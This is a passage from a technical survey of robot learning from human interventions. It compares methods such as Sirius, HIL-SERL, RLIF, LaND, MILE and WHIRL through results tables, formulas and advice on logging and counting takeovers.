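| Other robot steps | 55% | 20% | 0.36 |

The figure of 15 steps comes from the operator's reaction time of about two seconds. Spencer and colleagues arrived at the same number for a different reason. An earlier method, intervention-weighted regression (IWR), also gives corrections half of the total weight, but it treats all other data as a single class. It therefore copies the mistakes made before a takeover and reduces the influence of the demonstrations.

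On two physical tasks, Liu and colleagues started from 30 demonstrations each and ran three rounds of deployment. A round ended when the operator had supplied a third as many samples as the demonstrations contained. After each round they tested the policy 32 times without help:

| Successes out of 32 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gear insertion, Sirius | 14 | 22 | 25 | 29 |
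| Gear insertion, IWR | 14 | 18 | 20 | 23 |
| Coffee pod packing, Sirius | 3 | 20 | 23 | 24 |
| Coffee pod packing, IWR | 3 | 15 | 19 | 21 |

Cloning Sirius's final data without weights gave only 11 and 14 successes. For gear insertion, that is no better than the starting policy, despite three rounds of extra data, so the weights clearly matter. Sirius's lead over IWR is less certain, because each figure comes from a single training run and a gap of three successes in 32 could easily be chance. However, Sirius was ahead after every round on both tasks.

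The team also tried offline reinforcement learning, which estimates how good each action was and copies the better ones. It had 12 and 13 successes. Liu and colleagues point out that the person rescued every run, so every run in the data ends in success and provides little information for a method that has to learn which situations are bad.

As the policies improved, the human share of steps fell in every task, and it fell further with Sirius than with IWR. In a simulated nut-assembly task, interventions also became rarer and shorter.

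Two further tests in simulation suggest that the corrections are valuable. Performance peaked when corrections had half of the weight in training. With less, the policy made poor use of them, and with more, the data became too uniform. The researchers also capped the memory at 500 runs, although the robot had collected more than 3,000 in one task and 1,600 in the other. Of five strategies for choosing which runs to discard, only discarding those with the fewest interventions first did as well as keeping everything, and with it training converged twice as fast.

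These results all came from one operator per task. In the longer journal version of the paper, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2024) asked twelve students to each give 50 demonstrations of simulated nut assembly and then supervise 150 runs. Only four had operated a robot remotely before. Policies trained on a single student's data succeeded between 44.8% and 72.7% of the time. Across students, the share of steps under human control ranged from 19% to 57%, and the number of interventions per run from 1.8 to 5.2. Data drawn from all twelve produced a worse policy than the same amount from the best third. Sirius still did better than IWR and unweighted cloning on the pooled data, but its weights depend only on a sample's source, so a clumsy correction counts as much as a skilful one.

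### HIL-SERL: corrections as experience

Reinforcement learning can avoid that problem because it evaluates actions by their results. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that learns this way on physical robots.

1. The developers train a classifier to recognise from camera images whether the task is complete. It supplies the only reward, which is positive on completion and zero otherwise.
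2. A person gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a *demo buffer*.
3. The robot practises, and a person takes over when needed. The data from this practice go into an *RL buffer*.
4. A separate process trains the policy continuously, drawing half of its samples from each buffer, and regularly sends the robot an updated version.

Half of the samples come from the demo buffer, so a couple of dozen demonstrations keep their influence however much the robot practises. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which uses HIL-SERL as a baseline, also describes it as combining demonstrations and online interventions in its buffers.

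As in ThriftyDAgger, a network $Q(s,a)$ learns to estimate the discounted chance of success after action $a$ in state $s$. Here, training also adjusts the policy to favour actions that this network, the *critic*, rates highly, with a small bonus for varied behaviour. The policy is not trained to copy the person, and because the critic learns from what happens after each correction, it can learn that a person's action was poor. The discount also makes an early success worth more than a late one, so the policy can become faster than the people who taught it.

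The method therefore requires less of the person, who only has to help the robot succeed often enough that it has some reward to learn from. But the developers also need a reliable classifier and a low-level controller that keeps the robot safe while it tries random actions.

The tasks included flipping an object in a pan, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and fitting a timing belt with two arms. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the policies succeeded nearly every time on almost all of the tasks. Policies trained by imitation learning on the same amount of human data succeeded about half as often on average and took 1.8 times as long to finish. An earlier version of the system learned from demonstrations alone, and Luo and colleagues say that adding corrections was crucial on the harder tasks.

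### How good corrections actually are

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested the assumption that corrections are good. Eight people experienced in operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. This produced about 200,000 steps of data, about 40,000 of them under human control. For each task, the researchers also trained a strong reference policy and a critic that could score any action by how soon it should lead to success.

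People usually stepped in after the robot had stopped making progress or started to lose ground, not because it had just made a bad move. By the critic's scores, its actions at the moment of takeover were about as good as at other times. A rule based on stalled progress predicted takeovers in new data better than one based on bad actions. Still, only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted happened, compared with 8.4% for random guesses, so most of what makes a person step in remains unexplained.

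The corrections were often poor. Depending on the participant, the human's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A typical action during a correction left the robot about 3.2 times as many steps from success as the best available action would have, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations. After 30% of interventions, the robot was further from its goal than when they began.

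These figures probably make the corrections look somewhat worse than they were. The critic learned mainly from the reference policy's way of doing the task, so its scores are least reliable for approaches that policy never used. If the reference policy grasps an object from the left, a person who grasps it from the right may get a low score for a sound plan. Teegavarapu and colleagues found this kind of divergence when they compared people's corrections with the policies the robots finally learned. The participants also worked from two camera views on a screen, with a simplified controller that couldn't rotate the gripper. But demonstrations scored clearly better on the same scale, so people do seem to be less skilful when they take over mid-task than when they do the whole task themselves.

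This is a problem for HG-DAgger, which copies corrections as they are, and for Sirius, which copies them with extra weight. Teegavarapu and colleagues propose treating a correction as a hint about where to explore. Their method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a small extra reward for each step of a correction, on top of the task reward. With a single critic, this bonus would also raise the estimated value of the actions that got the robot into trouble, because a critic passes reward back to earlier steps. Q-OIL avoids this by training two critics. The first uses only the task reward. The second adds the bonus but takes its estimate of future reward from the first, so the bonus never reaches the steps before the takeover. The robot receives the bonus less often as interventions become rarer.

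Q-OIL did best and needed the fewest interventions in a comparison with five alternatives, in which four people supervised two simulated tasks. HG-DAgger learned something but copied too many poor actions. HIL-SERL failed to learn in the time allowed and required much more human effort. This is consistent with HIL-SERL's near-perfect results elsewhere, because Q-OIL's tests deliberately used a small training budget. The comparison suggests that HIL-SERL needs more practice time to tolerate poor corrections.

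The researchers refined a vision-language-action model on two physical tasks for a two-armed robot, comparing Q-OIL with a method that combines reinforcement learning with copying the human corrections. With Q-OIL, the robot completed 50% of bag-packing trials, while with the other method it completed none. It completed 70% of pouring trials with Q-OIL and 30% with the other method, though each method had only 10 pouring trials. Q-OIL also needed 17 human takeovers during training on the bag task, compared with 36 for the other method.

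### The jump at the moment of takeover

Some bad corrections come from the controls. With a simple gripper, a takeover only changes who sends the commands. With a robot hand that has 21 joints, the operator wears a glove, and the robot's hand copies the operator's. If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's hand is open, the robot's fingers open at the moment of takeover and it drops the drill. The log then records the drop as the operator's action.

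Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, call this a gesture jump. Their system, HandITL, records the position of both hands at the moment of takeover, $t_0$, and from then on transfers only the *changes* in the operator's hand. If $v_i(t)$ is the vector from the wrist to fingertip $i$ at time $t$, the software looks for a robot hand position in which

$$v_i^{\text{robot}}(t) - v_i^{\text{robot}}(t_0) \approx v_i^{\text{human}}(t) - v_i^{\text{human}}(t_0),$$

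with extra terms for firm pinches, for avoiding collisions between fingers and for smooth motion. An operator who doesn't move leaves the robot's grip as it was. For the arms, the system adds the speed of the operator's wrist to the movement that the policy has planned, so the correction fades out when the operator holds still.

In a task with a small bread clip, this reduced the average jump by 99.8% compared with switching straight to the operator's hand position. Operators also picked up and placed small parts faster afterwards, taking 42.8 seconds on average instead of 52.9, with one failed grasp in ten trials instead of eight. They did slightly worse at pulling a drill's trigger, succeeding in 8 of 10 trials instead of all 10, because they had to get used to a less direct mapping.

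Li and colleagues then compared corrections with further demonstrations by adding one hour of either to the data for a policy trained on 20 hours of remotely operated demonstrations. With the same amount of training, the policies given corrections scored 19% higher on average across three long tasks than those given more demonstrations. Li and colleagues used plain supervised training on a mixture of old and new data, and a similar method failed for Fang and colleagues on two tasks. One difference is that Li and colleagues limited the new data to a third of the mixture. Another may be the quality of the corrections.

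The best data generally came from a *copilot* mode, in which the policy keeps controlling the robot and the person only nudges it. Li and colleagues think this is because the robot stays closer to the situations it would reach alone. The ranking of the two intervention modes is tentative because each policy had only ten test runs. Li and colleagues also warn that corrections can include panicky movements, which they don't yet have a way to filter out.

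### Who gets the credit for a success

Suppose a robot nearly drops a bottle, a person rescues it, and the robot finishes the job. A critic that scores every step by the run's outcome learns to score the near-drop as good. If the run fails despite the rescue, the critic learns to score the rescue as bad.

To prevent this, Fang and colleagues divide each run according to who was in control. Their method, HABC, uses the outcome in the following way:

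- If nobody intervened, the outcome applies to the whole run.
- If somebody did, it applies only to the robot's steps after the last hand-back. Earlier robot steps get no label.
- Human steps never get an outcome label. The policy copies them, and the successful ones also show how long the rest of the task should take.

HABC turns these labels into a weight for each of the robot's steps. One part of the critic estimates the probability $p$ that the robot will succeed from its current state, and another estimates how many steps remain. The weight is

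$$g = 1 + \tanh\big((1-p)\,A_v + p\,A_e\big),$$

where $A_v$ measures how much the step improved the chance of success and $A_e$ how much time it saved. When failure is likely, what counts is staying in the game, and when success is nearly certain, what counts is speed. The weight always lies between 0 and 2. Steps from runs that the robot failed alone get a weight of 0.

After three rounds of 100 runs, HABC raised the success rates on the three tasks from 36%, 44% and 12% to 60%, 78% and 22%. With more rounds, the best versions reached 92%, 88% and 38%. Each figure comes from 50 trials. It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the labelling rule, because the closest comparison in the paper also changes how the critic's estimates become weights. The argument for the rule still seems sound, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if the log misplaces the boundary between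 robot and human control.

### What to log for each takeover

The four methods need different parts of the record. The table shows what each does with the 70-step run from the first section, assuming the run succeeded. In that run, the car turned too late and the supervisor steered it clear.

| Steps | HG-DAgger | Sirius | HIL-SERL | HABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25, policy drives well | unused | copied, low weight | experience | no outcome label |
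| 26–40, policy heads for the wall | unused | weight 0 | experience | no outcome label |
| 41–52, supervisor corrects | copied | copied, high weight | experience | copied, no outcome label |
| 53–70, policy drives on | unused | copied, low weight | experience | labelled a success |

A team that stores only steps 41–52 has committed itself to HG-DAgger. To keep the other options open, a log should include:

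- The whole run, with what the robot observed and did at every step.
- Who was in control at every step. The control software should write this down at the moment of the switch, because Sirius and HABC both depend on exact boundaries.
- The action the policy would have taken at each step of human control. Without it, nobody can check whether the person did better, as Teegavarapu and colleagues did. In a copilot mode, the log needs the person's input and the policy's command separately, since the robot carries out a blend of the two.
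- How the run ended, including failures. Sirius's data contained only successes, which left offline reinforcement learning with little to learn from.
- An anonymous code for the operator, and the control device. The twelve students' data differed enough to move a policy's success rate by almost 28 percentage points.
- The version of the policy. Takeovers from an old version show the faults of a robot that no longer exists, and Fang and colleagues set a cut-off for outdated runs.
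- The reason for the takeover, which could be a single button for "stuck", "dangerous" or "other". Some takeovers have nothing to do with the robot. In Li and colleagues' tests, operators who ran out of room to move would let go, reset their hands and take over again. They logged these resets separately, but a log without reasons would show two interventions where the robot needed help once.

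## Training on when the person stepped in

Copying a person's corrections works only if they do the task well from the moment they take over, and the operators in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues often didn't. But a supervisor who steers a robot badly may still be right that it needed steering, so other methods train on when the person intervened instead. These methods need the supervisor to step in at roughly the right times, but not to steer well afterwards.

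Noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it. The supervisor in the first section who slams on the brakes is right that something is wrong, but by then has no other option.

### RLIF: a penalty for each takeover

RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback), the 2023 method by Luo and colleagues, turns takeovers into a reward. Its loop looks much like HG-DAgger's:

1. The policy runs, and the supervisor takes over and hands back at will.
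2. The computer gives each step a reward. The step just before a takeover gets −1, and every other step gets 0.
3. All the steps go into the data set, including the robot's own.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on the whole data set to collect as much reward as possible, and the loop starts again.

The algorithm in step 4 has to be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions the current policy did not choose, because the data include the person's steering and runs of older policies. Luo and colleagues used an existing algorithm, RLPD, unchanged. They also started the data set with a few demonstrations, whose steps all had a reward of 0.

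Nobody has to write a reward function or, as in HIL-SERL, train a classifier to recognise success. The robot learns the goal only from when the supervisor steps in or holds back, and from any demonstrations. The supervisor's actions are used as experience, but the policy isn't trained to imitate them, so it doesn't learn to copy clumsy corrections and can outperform the supervisor.

In the 70-step run from the first section, the supervisor took over at step 41, so step 40 gets −1. The critic passes this penalty back to earlier steps, shrinking it slightly each time. With a discount of 0.99 per step, this run alone would make step 40 worth −1, step 26 worth −0.87 and step 10 worth −0.74. Step 10 looks almost as bad as step 26, although the car was driving well at step 10 and started to turn too late at step 26. In some other runs, the car passes through the same stretch of corridor, turns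 in time and gets no penalty, so the critic gradually learns that the late turn leads to the penalty, not the corridor. Spencer and colleagues had to guess that the blame went back 15 steps. RLIF learns how far back it goes, but needs more driving to do so.

No policy can score better than 0, and a robot that sits still will score 0 if the supervisor never intervenes. RLIF therefore relies on the supervisor to step in when the robot makes no progress as well as when it makes a mistake. People apparently do, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that stalled progress usually prompts a takeover. Their finding also makes it seem rather arbitrary to put the whole penalty on the last action before the takeover.

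### What the supervisor has to get right

If supervisors stepped in at random, the penalties would contain no information about the task. Luo and colleagues therefore assume a link between takeovers and bad actions:

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s, \pi^{\text{exp}}(s)) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s, \pi(s)) + \delta,\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

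Here $\pi(s)$ is the robot's action in state $s$, and $\pi^{\text{exp}}(s)$ is what the supervisor would do there. $Q^{\text{ref}}$ is the supervisor's estimate of how well things will go after each action. The supervisor objects when their own action looks better than the robot's by more than $\delta$, so a supervisor with a small $\delta$ objects to small differences. $\beta$ is the probability that the supervisor takes over when they object and leaves the robot alone when they don't. In the simulations it was 0.95, so the supervisor missed 5% of the bad moments and stepped in needlessly at 5% of the good ones.

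The formula treats the supervisor's judgement separately from their skill. $Q^{\text{ref}}$ belongs to a *reference policy*, $\pi^{\text{ref}}$, which may be much better than any policy the supervisor can carry out. For example, someone who is clumsy with a remote control can still see that a peg is missing its hole.

Luo and colleagues use this model to bound how far the finished policy $\tilde\pi$ can fall short of the best possible one. With $V$ for the total discounted reward that a policy earns on the true task, and $V^*$ for the best possible total, the RLIF bound is

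$$V^* - V^{\tilde\pi} \le \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

and the corresponding bound for DAgger is

$$V^* - V^{\tilde\pi} \le V^* - V^{\text{exp}} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term on the right is the teacher's shortfall. Under DAgger, it depends on how well the supervisor performs the task. Under RLIF, it depends on either the supervisor's performance or their judgement, whichever is better.

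The second term is the slack left by the supervisor's tolerance. Since $\beta$ is above one half, an objectionable action draws a takeover more often than an acceptable one, so a policy that minimises takeovers avoids objectionable actions in every state. Each remaining action can still be worse than the teacher's by up to $\delta$ without the supervisor objecting. The policy's action differs from the teacher's in a share $\epsilon$ of states, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the slack is $1 \times 0.1 \times 100 = 10$.

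If the best policy earns 100, the reference policy 90 and the supervisor 75, RLIF's policy falls short of the best by at most 20 and DAgger's by at most 35. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. But these are upper bounds. A policy that can fall short by at most 35 may in fact fall short by 5, so a smaller bound doesn't show that RLIF will do better on any particular task. RLIF's bound can also be the larger one, because its $\epsilon$ is the larger of two disagreements, with the supervisor and with the reference policy, while DAgger's $\epsilon$ covers only the disagreement with the supervisor.

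The theorem also assumes that the supervisor would never object to their own way of doing the task. The proof then places the finished policy within the slack of both the reference policy and the supervisor, so the supervisor can differ from the reference policy by at most twice the slack, which is 20 points in the example. This excludes a supervisor with excellent judgement and very poor skill, the most interesting case for RLIF, unless the slack is so large that the bound means little. Evidence for that case has to come from experiments.

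### How well RLIF works

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on three simulated tasks: turning a pen to a target angle with a 24-joint robot hand, walking on two legs ("walker") and hopping on one ("hopper"). A program acted as the supervisor, at three skill levels per task. For the pen, the scores are success rates. For the other two, 100 is the score of a strong reference policy. "Random timing" is RLIF with a supervisor that steps in at random times.

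| Task and supervisor | RLIF | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger | DAgger | Cloning, no supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, average of three supervisors | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 | 40.9 | 54.1 |
| Pen, weakest (scores about 10) | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 8.9 | |
| Walker, average | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 | 30.3 | 44.5 |
| Walker, weakest (about 20) | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 | |
| Hopper, average | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 | 42.9 | 64.8 |
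| Hopper, weakest (about 15) | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 | 19.5 | |

On the pen task, changing only the timing from random to informed more than doubled the success rate, so the timing clearly gave the robot useful information. Even the weakest supervisors had little effect on RLIF's scores on the walker and hopper, where its policies scored above 100 under supervisors who scored 15 or 20. Copying these supervisors hurt performance, and on both tasks HG-DAgger's average is lower than that of plain cloning, which had no supervisor.

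However, the comparison with HG-DAgger changes both the learning method and the rule for when the supervisor steps in. RLIF's supervisor used the value function of a strong policy to decide when to step in. HG-DAgger's supervisor stepped in whenever the robot's action differed from its own by more than a threshold, whether or not the difference mattered. Some of RLIF's lead may therefore come from a better rule for stepping in.

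RLIF still needs a competent supervisor, but it changes what that person has to be good at. Its results depend heavily on how well the supervisor judges when to step in. On the walker task, Luo and colleagues replaced the strong value function behind that judgement with one from a policy that scored about 10. RLIF's score fell from 102.9 to 33.6 with the weakest supervisor and from 109.0 to 78.9 with the strongest, where the results also varied widely between runs.

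The hopper's score of 90.9 with random timing is also surprising. Random penalties contain no information about hopping, yet the policies did much better than HG-DAgger's. This is probably because the data set started with 50 expert runs, all with reward 0, while the robot's own runs received penalties at random. The critic would then learn to prefer behavior that resembled the expert's. If so, some of RLIF's success with informed timing may have the same cause.

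Copying also won in one case. When the walker's supervisor was near perfect and took control for a randomly chosen 85% of the steps, HG-DAgger scored 112.7, while RLIF scored 109.0 with its usual timing. The gap is small but fits the theory, since learning from the signal adds nothing when the corrections are already excellent. The learning algorithm matters too. IQL, which was designed for fixed data sets, averaged only 43, 38 and 27 on the three tasks with the informed supervisor.

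The method depends on people's takeovers being informative enough to learn from. Luo and colleagues had an operator supervise a seven-joint arm that learned from camera images, starting from five mediocre demonstrations. The operator took control by touching a 3D mouse and handed it back by letting go. The first task was to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes including resets and pauses, the policy succeeded in all 20 test trials. The second task was to unfold a cloth by hooking it and pulling, and after seven rounds the policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. Writing a reward function for unfolding cloth is hard, so this result shows the method's appeal well. But each attempt lasted at most five seconds, or 50 steps, so the penalty for a takeover always came soon after the action that led to it. In a task lasting several minutes,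 it would be much harder to work out which action was to blame.

### Predicting the takeover: LaND

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) treated takeovers as something to avoid before RLIF did. It used *disengagements*, the self-driving industry's word for takeovers, to train a small wheeled robot to drive along pavements. A person followed with a remote control and switched off the autonomy if the robot hit something or drove into the street or a driveway, then put the robot back on the pavement and switched the autonomy on again. Companies already collect this kind of data whenever they test a self-driving vehicle, mostly to find bugs.

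LaND has no reward and no critic. It trains a network to predict, from the current camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands, the probability of a disengagement at each step of the plan. While driving, the robot:

1. considers thousands of possible steering sequences,
2. picks the one with the lowest total predicted probability of disengagement (plus, where there is a junction, a term for heading the right way),
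3. carries out only the first command, and plans again.

Disengagements are rare, so half of each training batch consists of sequences that end in one. If a disengagement falls inside a planned sequence, every later step is also labeled as disengaged, on the assumption that a robot in the road stays there whatever it does next. The robot is never trained to copy the person's steering back to the pavement.

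The data covered 17.4 km in six hours, with 1,926 disengagements, or one every 9 metres. On 2.3 km of new pavement, LaND drove an average of 87.5 metres before a disengagement, and a cloned policy drove 13.4. Kahn and colleagues also trained an existing reinforcement-learning method on the same data, with a reward of −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise, and that policy averaged 2.0 metres. RLIF used essentially the same reward three years later.

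The reward alone doesn't make the method work. Kahn and colleagues had to rebuild the reinforcement-learning method without its source code, and they trained it on a fixed data set collected mostly by other policies, which older algorithms of this type handle badly. RLIF used a more suitable algorithm and let the robot practise between rounds. LaND avoids the difficulty by treating the problem as prediction, which is much more stable to train.

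LaND also improves with use. On a separate 1.3 km stretch, it averaged 101.2 metres between disengagements, then 218.3 metres after further training on the data from that drive. Both drives covered the same stretch, so some of this gain comes from familiarity with the route.

### Why rewarding the human's actions went wrong

At every step of a takeover, the person and the policy each propose an action for the same situation, and the person's action overrides the policy's. RLIF does not use this evidence, although collecting it takes no extra human effort. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses both actions.

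Peng and colleagues explain why it doesn't work to give the person's action a reward of +1 and the overruled action −1. A critic learns from what happened after an action, and the overruled action never happened, so there is no next state from which to compute its value. Only the +1 can be used. In a preliminary experiment with this reward, the policy learned nothing useful however much the person helped. It collected +1 whenever the person was in control, so it learned to misbehave constantly to make the person take over. RLIF avoids this problem by giving takeovers a negative reward.

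Their solution, *proxy value propagation*, skips the reward and sets the critic's values directly. For every step of human control, with $a_h$ for the person's action and $a_n$ for the policy's, training minimises

$$\left(Q(s, a_h) - 1\right)^2 + \left(Q(s, a_n) + 1\right)^2.$$

This expands to $2\,(Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h))$, which pushes the value of the person's action above the value of the policy's, plus $Q(s,a_h)^2 + Q(s,a_n)^2 + 2$, which keeps either value from growing without limit. A second loss term, the usual critic update with the reward removed, spreads these values to the steps where nobody intervened. The policy learns to choose the actions with the highest values.

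Peng and colleagues had people train agents this way in grid worlds and driving simulators, including the game Grand Theft Auto V, using a keyboard, a gamepad or a steering wheel. The agents learned faster and performed better than agents trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Participants in a user study also found the method easier to work with than other training methods that involve a person.

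The method assumes that the person's action is worth +1, an assumption RLIF was designed to avoid, so it would presumably copy bad supervisors too. In theory, the spreading step also gives a high value to the step that led to the takeover, even if that step was the mistake, because the state in which the person took over contains an action worth +1. Teegavarapu and colleagues use two critics to prevent this kind of problem. Removing the reward at least stops the values from adding up over a long stretch of human control, so there is less to gain from provoking one.

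### When the person doesn't step in

RLIF gives every step without a takeover a reward of 0, whether the supervisor thought the step was good or barely acceptable. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık criticises such methods for penalising every intervention equally, which loses the reasons behind it. Bıyık proposes modelling how the person decides whether to step in, so that a decision not to step in also counts as evidence.

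Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, do this for a person who has to decide before seeing what the robot will do next. Their example is a robot arm that moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. The person expects a collision and steps in. If the jar is plastic, they are less likely to bother, because less is at stake. The probability of a takeover is

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_h}\Big[\Phi\big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s,a')] - c\big)\Big].$$

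Here $a$ is what the person would do, $\hat\pi$ is what the person *expects* the robot to do, and $c$ is the effort of stepping in. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability. As an invented example, suppose the person's action is better than the expected one by 3 for the glass jar and by 0.5 for the plastic one, and $c = 1$. The probabilities of a takeover are 98% for the glass jar and 31% for the plastic one. If stepping in took no effort ($c = 0$), the probability for the plastic jar would rise to 69%.

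This formula needs the value $Q$ of every action, which nobody knows. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the person chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, so that better actions are more likely. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference in the logarithms of their probabilities,

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') = \ln \pi_h(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_h(a' \mid s),$$

and $Q$ disappears from the model. What remains is a model of how the person acts and a model of what the person expects from the robot. MILE uses the robot's policy as the first and a second network as the second, and trains both together. Half of the loss measures how well they predict when the person stepped in, and the other half measures how well the policy reproduces what the person then did.

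MILE trains on every step of the run. Where the person did not step in, training favours policies under which the robot's expected action was nearly as good as the person's own. Neither MILE nor RLIF needs a task reward, but only MILE learns from the corrections as examples.

This makes a big difference when data are scarce. On four simulated tasks, with at most 15 runs for MILE and the same number of interventions for the other methods, MILE did best or tied for best. RLIF tied with it on one task and was unreliable on the rest, probably because it had too few samples. Two of the tasks were also tested over 20 rounds of one run each. MILE matched the program that supervised it within 10 rounds and then overtook it, while most of the other methods fell short.

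The simulated supervisors stepped in according to MILE's own formula, though, so they behaved as the method assumes. The tests with people are better evidence. A robot arm had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole, starting from a policy that couldn't do it. After four rounds of three runs each, MILE's policy succeeded 80% of the time, while three methods that copy corrections hardly improved. Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked ten people to supervise the same task, with no instructions on how often to step in. They were in control around 30–40% of the time. MILE's model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier data, and better than always guessing that they wouldn't step in.

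Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model uses only the current state. A real person may wait to see whether the robot recovers, or let it fail harmlessly. The model also assumes that the person's expectations of the robot are accurate, but a supervisor new to the robot may step in more out of surprise than because of danger. The effort $c$ has to be set by hand for each task.

### Keeping the operator's habits out of the reward

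Several methods from 2026 refine the penalty. *Res-HIL* (2026) adds it to an ordinary reward for completing the task and spreads it over several steps before the takeover, with the largest share on the last one. It penalizes only the first few interventions in each run, so that the penalties in a run with many interventions don't outweigh the reward for success. *GAINS* (2026) finds that people's intervention signals vary even when the robot's observations repeat, so it estimates a distribution of outcomes instead of a single average and prefers actions that are less likely to make the person intervene.

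*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents WHIRL, a method that keeps takeovers out of the reward. The task is to control a 16-joint robot hand on a moving arm. A cloned policy supplies the basic movement, and reinforcement learning adds small adjustments. The operator presses a foot pedal to take over, and the pedal labels every step as human or robot.

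From these data WHIRL trains a small *world model*, a set of networks that predict what happens one step ahead. For a given state and action, it predicts the next state, the reward $\hat r$, the probability $\hat d$ that the run ends, and the probability $\hat p$ that the operator will take over at the next step. Like HG-DAgger's doubt, the disagreement $u$ among several copies of the next-state network indicates how unfamiliar the situation is. Besides its usual objective, the policy then tries to maximise

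$$\hat r - \alpha_d\,\hat d - \alpha_i\,\hat p - \alpha_u\,u,$$

with weights of 1 for ending, 0.4 for a takeover and 1 for unfamiliarity. (A completed task has a reward of 10.) The model has less influence when $u$ is high.

The takeover prediction $\hat p$ appears only in this formula, and the critic never uses it. Yin and colleagues explain that $\hat p$ predicts how an operator behaves, which mixes real danger with the operator's habits and attention. If it were part of the reward, the critic would carry the effects of those habits back to every earlier step, and the best policy under that reward might avoid harmless situations in which an operator once happened to step in. In WHIRL, a wrong prediction can slightly change the policy but can't distort the estimate of how well the task is going. The objection applies to RLIF, whose reward comes entirely from this operator behavior, but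 RLIF can be used without a task reward, whereas WHIRL needs one.

WHIRL's headline metric is the *rolling intervention fraction*, the human share of steps over the last five runs. If run $i$ has $T_i$ steps, of which the operator controls $u_i$, then after run $k$ it is

$$\rho_k = \frac{\sum_{i=k-4}^{k} u_i}{\sum_{i=k-4}^{k} T_i}.$$

An intervention count gives a three-step tap on the pedal and a sixty-step rescue equal weight, while this fraction gives the rescue twenty times as much. Pooling five runs also smooths out the noise from single runs. When the robot learned to pull open a drawer, the final fraction was 0.018 with WHIRL and 0.113 for the same system without the world model, a reduction of 84%.

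A policy trained to avoid takeovers could lower this figure without getting any better at the task, so Yin and colleagues also measured the autonomous success rate, with the pedal disabled and the operator present only for an emergency stop:

| Task | Without the world model | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 25/30 | 30/30 |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 23/30 | 29/30 |
| Pick up and place | 18/30 | 27/30 |
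| Pull a drawer open | 15/20 | 19/20 |
| Open a drawer, put an object in, close it | 12/20 | 17/20 |

The gaps on the three picking tasks are unlikely to be due to chance, but those on the two drawer tasks could be. The table compares WHIRL with a system that has no world model, so it doesn't show how much the takeover prediction contributed. To measure that, Yin and colleagues set the weight of the takeover term to zero on two tasks and changed nothing else. Without the term, the human share of steps fell more slowly. On the drawer task the full system was briefly worse at first, presumably because it had seen too few takeovers to predict them. This test measured only the operator's workload, so it is still unclear whether predicting takeovers makes the robot more successful on its own.

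A single operator supervised every training run, one run per method and task, and knew which method was running. To limit the resulting bias, the operator pressed the pedal only if the robot was about to leave its workspace or had lost its grip on the object, let go as soon as the danger had passed, and was not allowed to tidy up the robot's posture. This rule makes the fractions comparable between methods, but it also makes the takeovers more regular than in ordinary use. Yin and colleagues warn that the prediction depends on its operator's threshold for stepping in, and that a much more cautious or more relaxed operator might require recalibrating it.

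## Counting interventions and reporting the count

Yin and colleagues could compare WHIRL with the system it extends because one operator followed one written rule for pressing the pedal and they always calculated the human share of steps the same way. Across papers and companies, operators and their rules differ, and developers count different events, divide them by different quantities and leave out different runs.

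### Units

| Unit | Works well for | Misleads when |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per episode | tasks with a clear start and end | episodes differ in length, or the count omits failed ones |
| Interventions per hour, or the mean time between them | working out how many people a site needs | robots work at different speeds |
| Interventions per kilometre, or the distance between them | driving | one route is harder than another |
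| Human share of steps | seeing how much of the work the person does | rescues are short but frequent |

LaND's pavement robot had 1,926 disengagements in 17.4 km and six hours, or 111 per kilometre and 321 per hour. If the robot had driven twice as fast and made the same mistakes in the same places, the hourly rate would have doubled while the rate per kilometre stayed the same.

Even the human share of steps has more than one definition. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) calculates the share for each run and averages the results, whereas Yin and colleagues pool the steps of five runs before dividing. If a person controls all of a 20-step run and none of a 180-step run, the first method gives 50% and the second gives 10%. The 2026 paper also counts steps at which the robot stops or asks for help, so a long wait for someone to arrive raises the rate before anyone intervenes.

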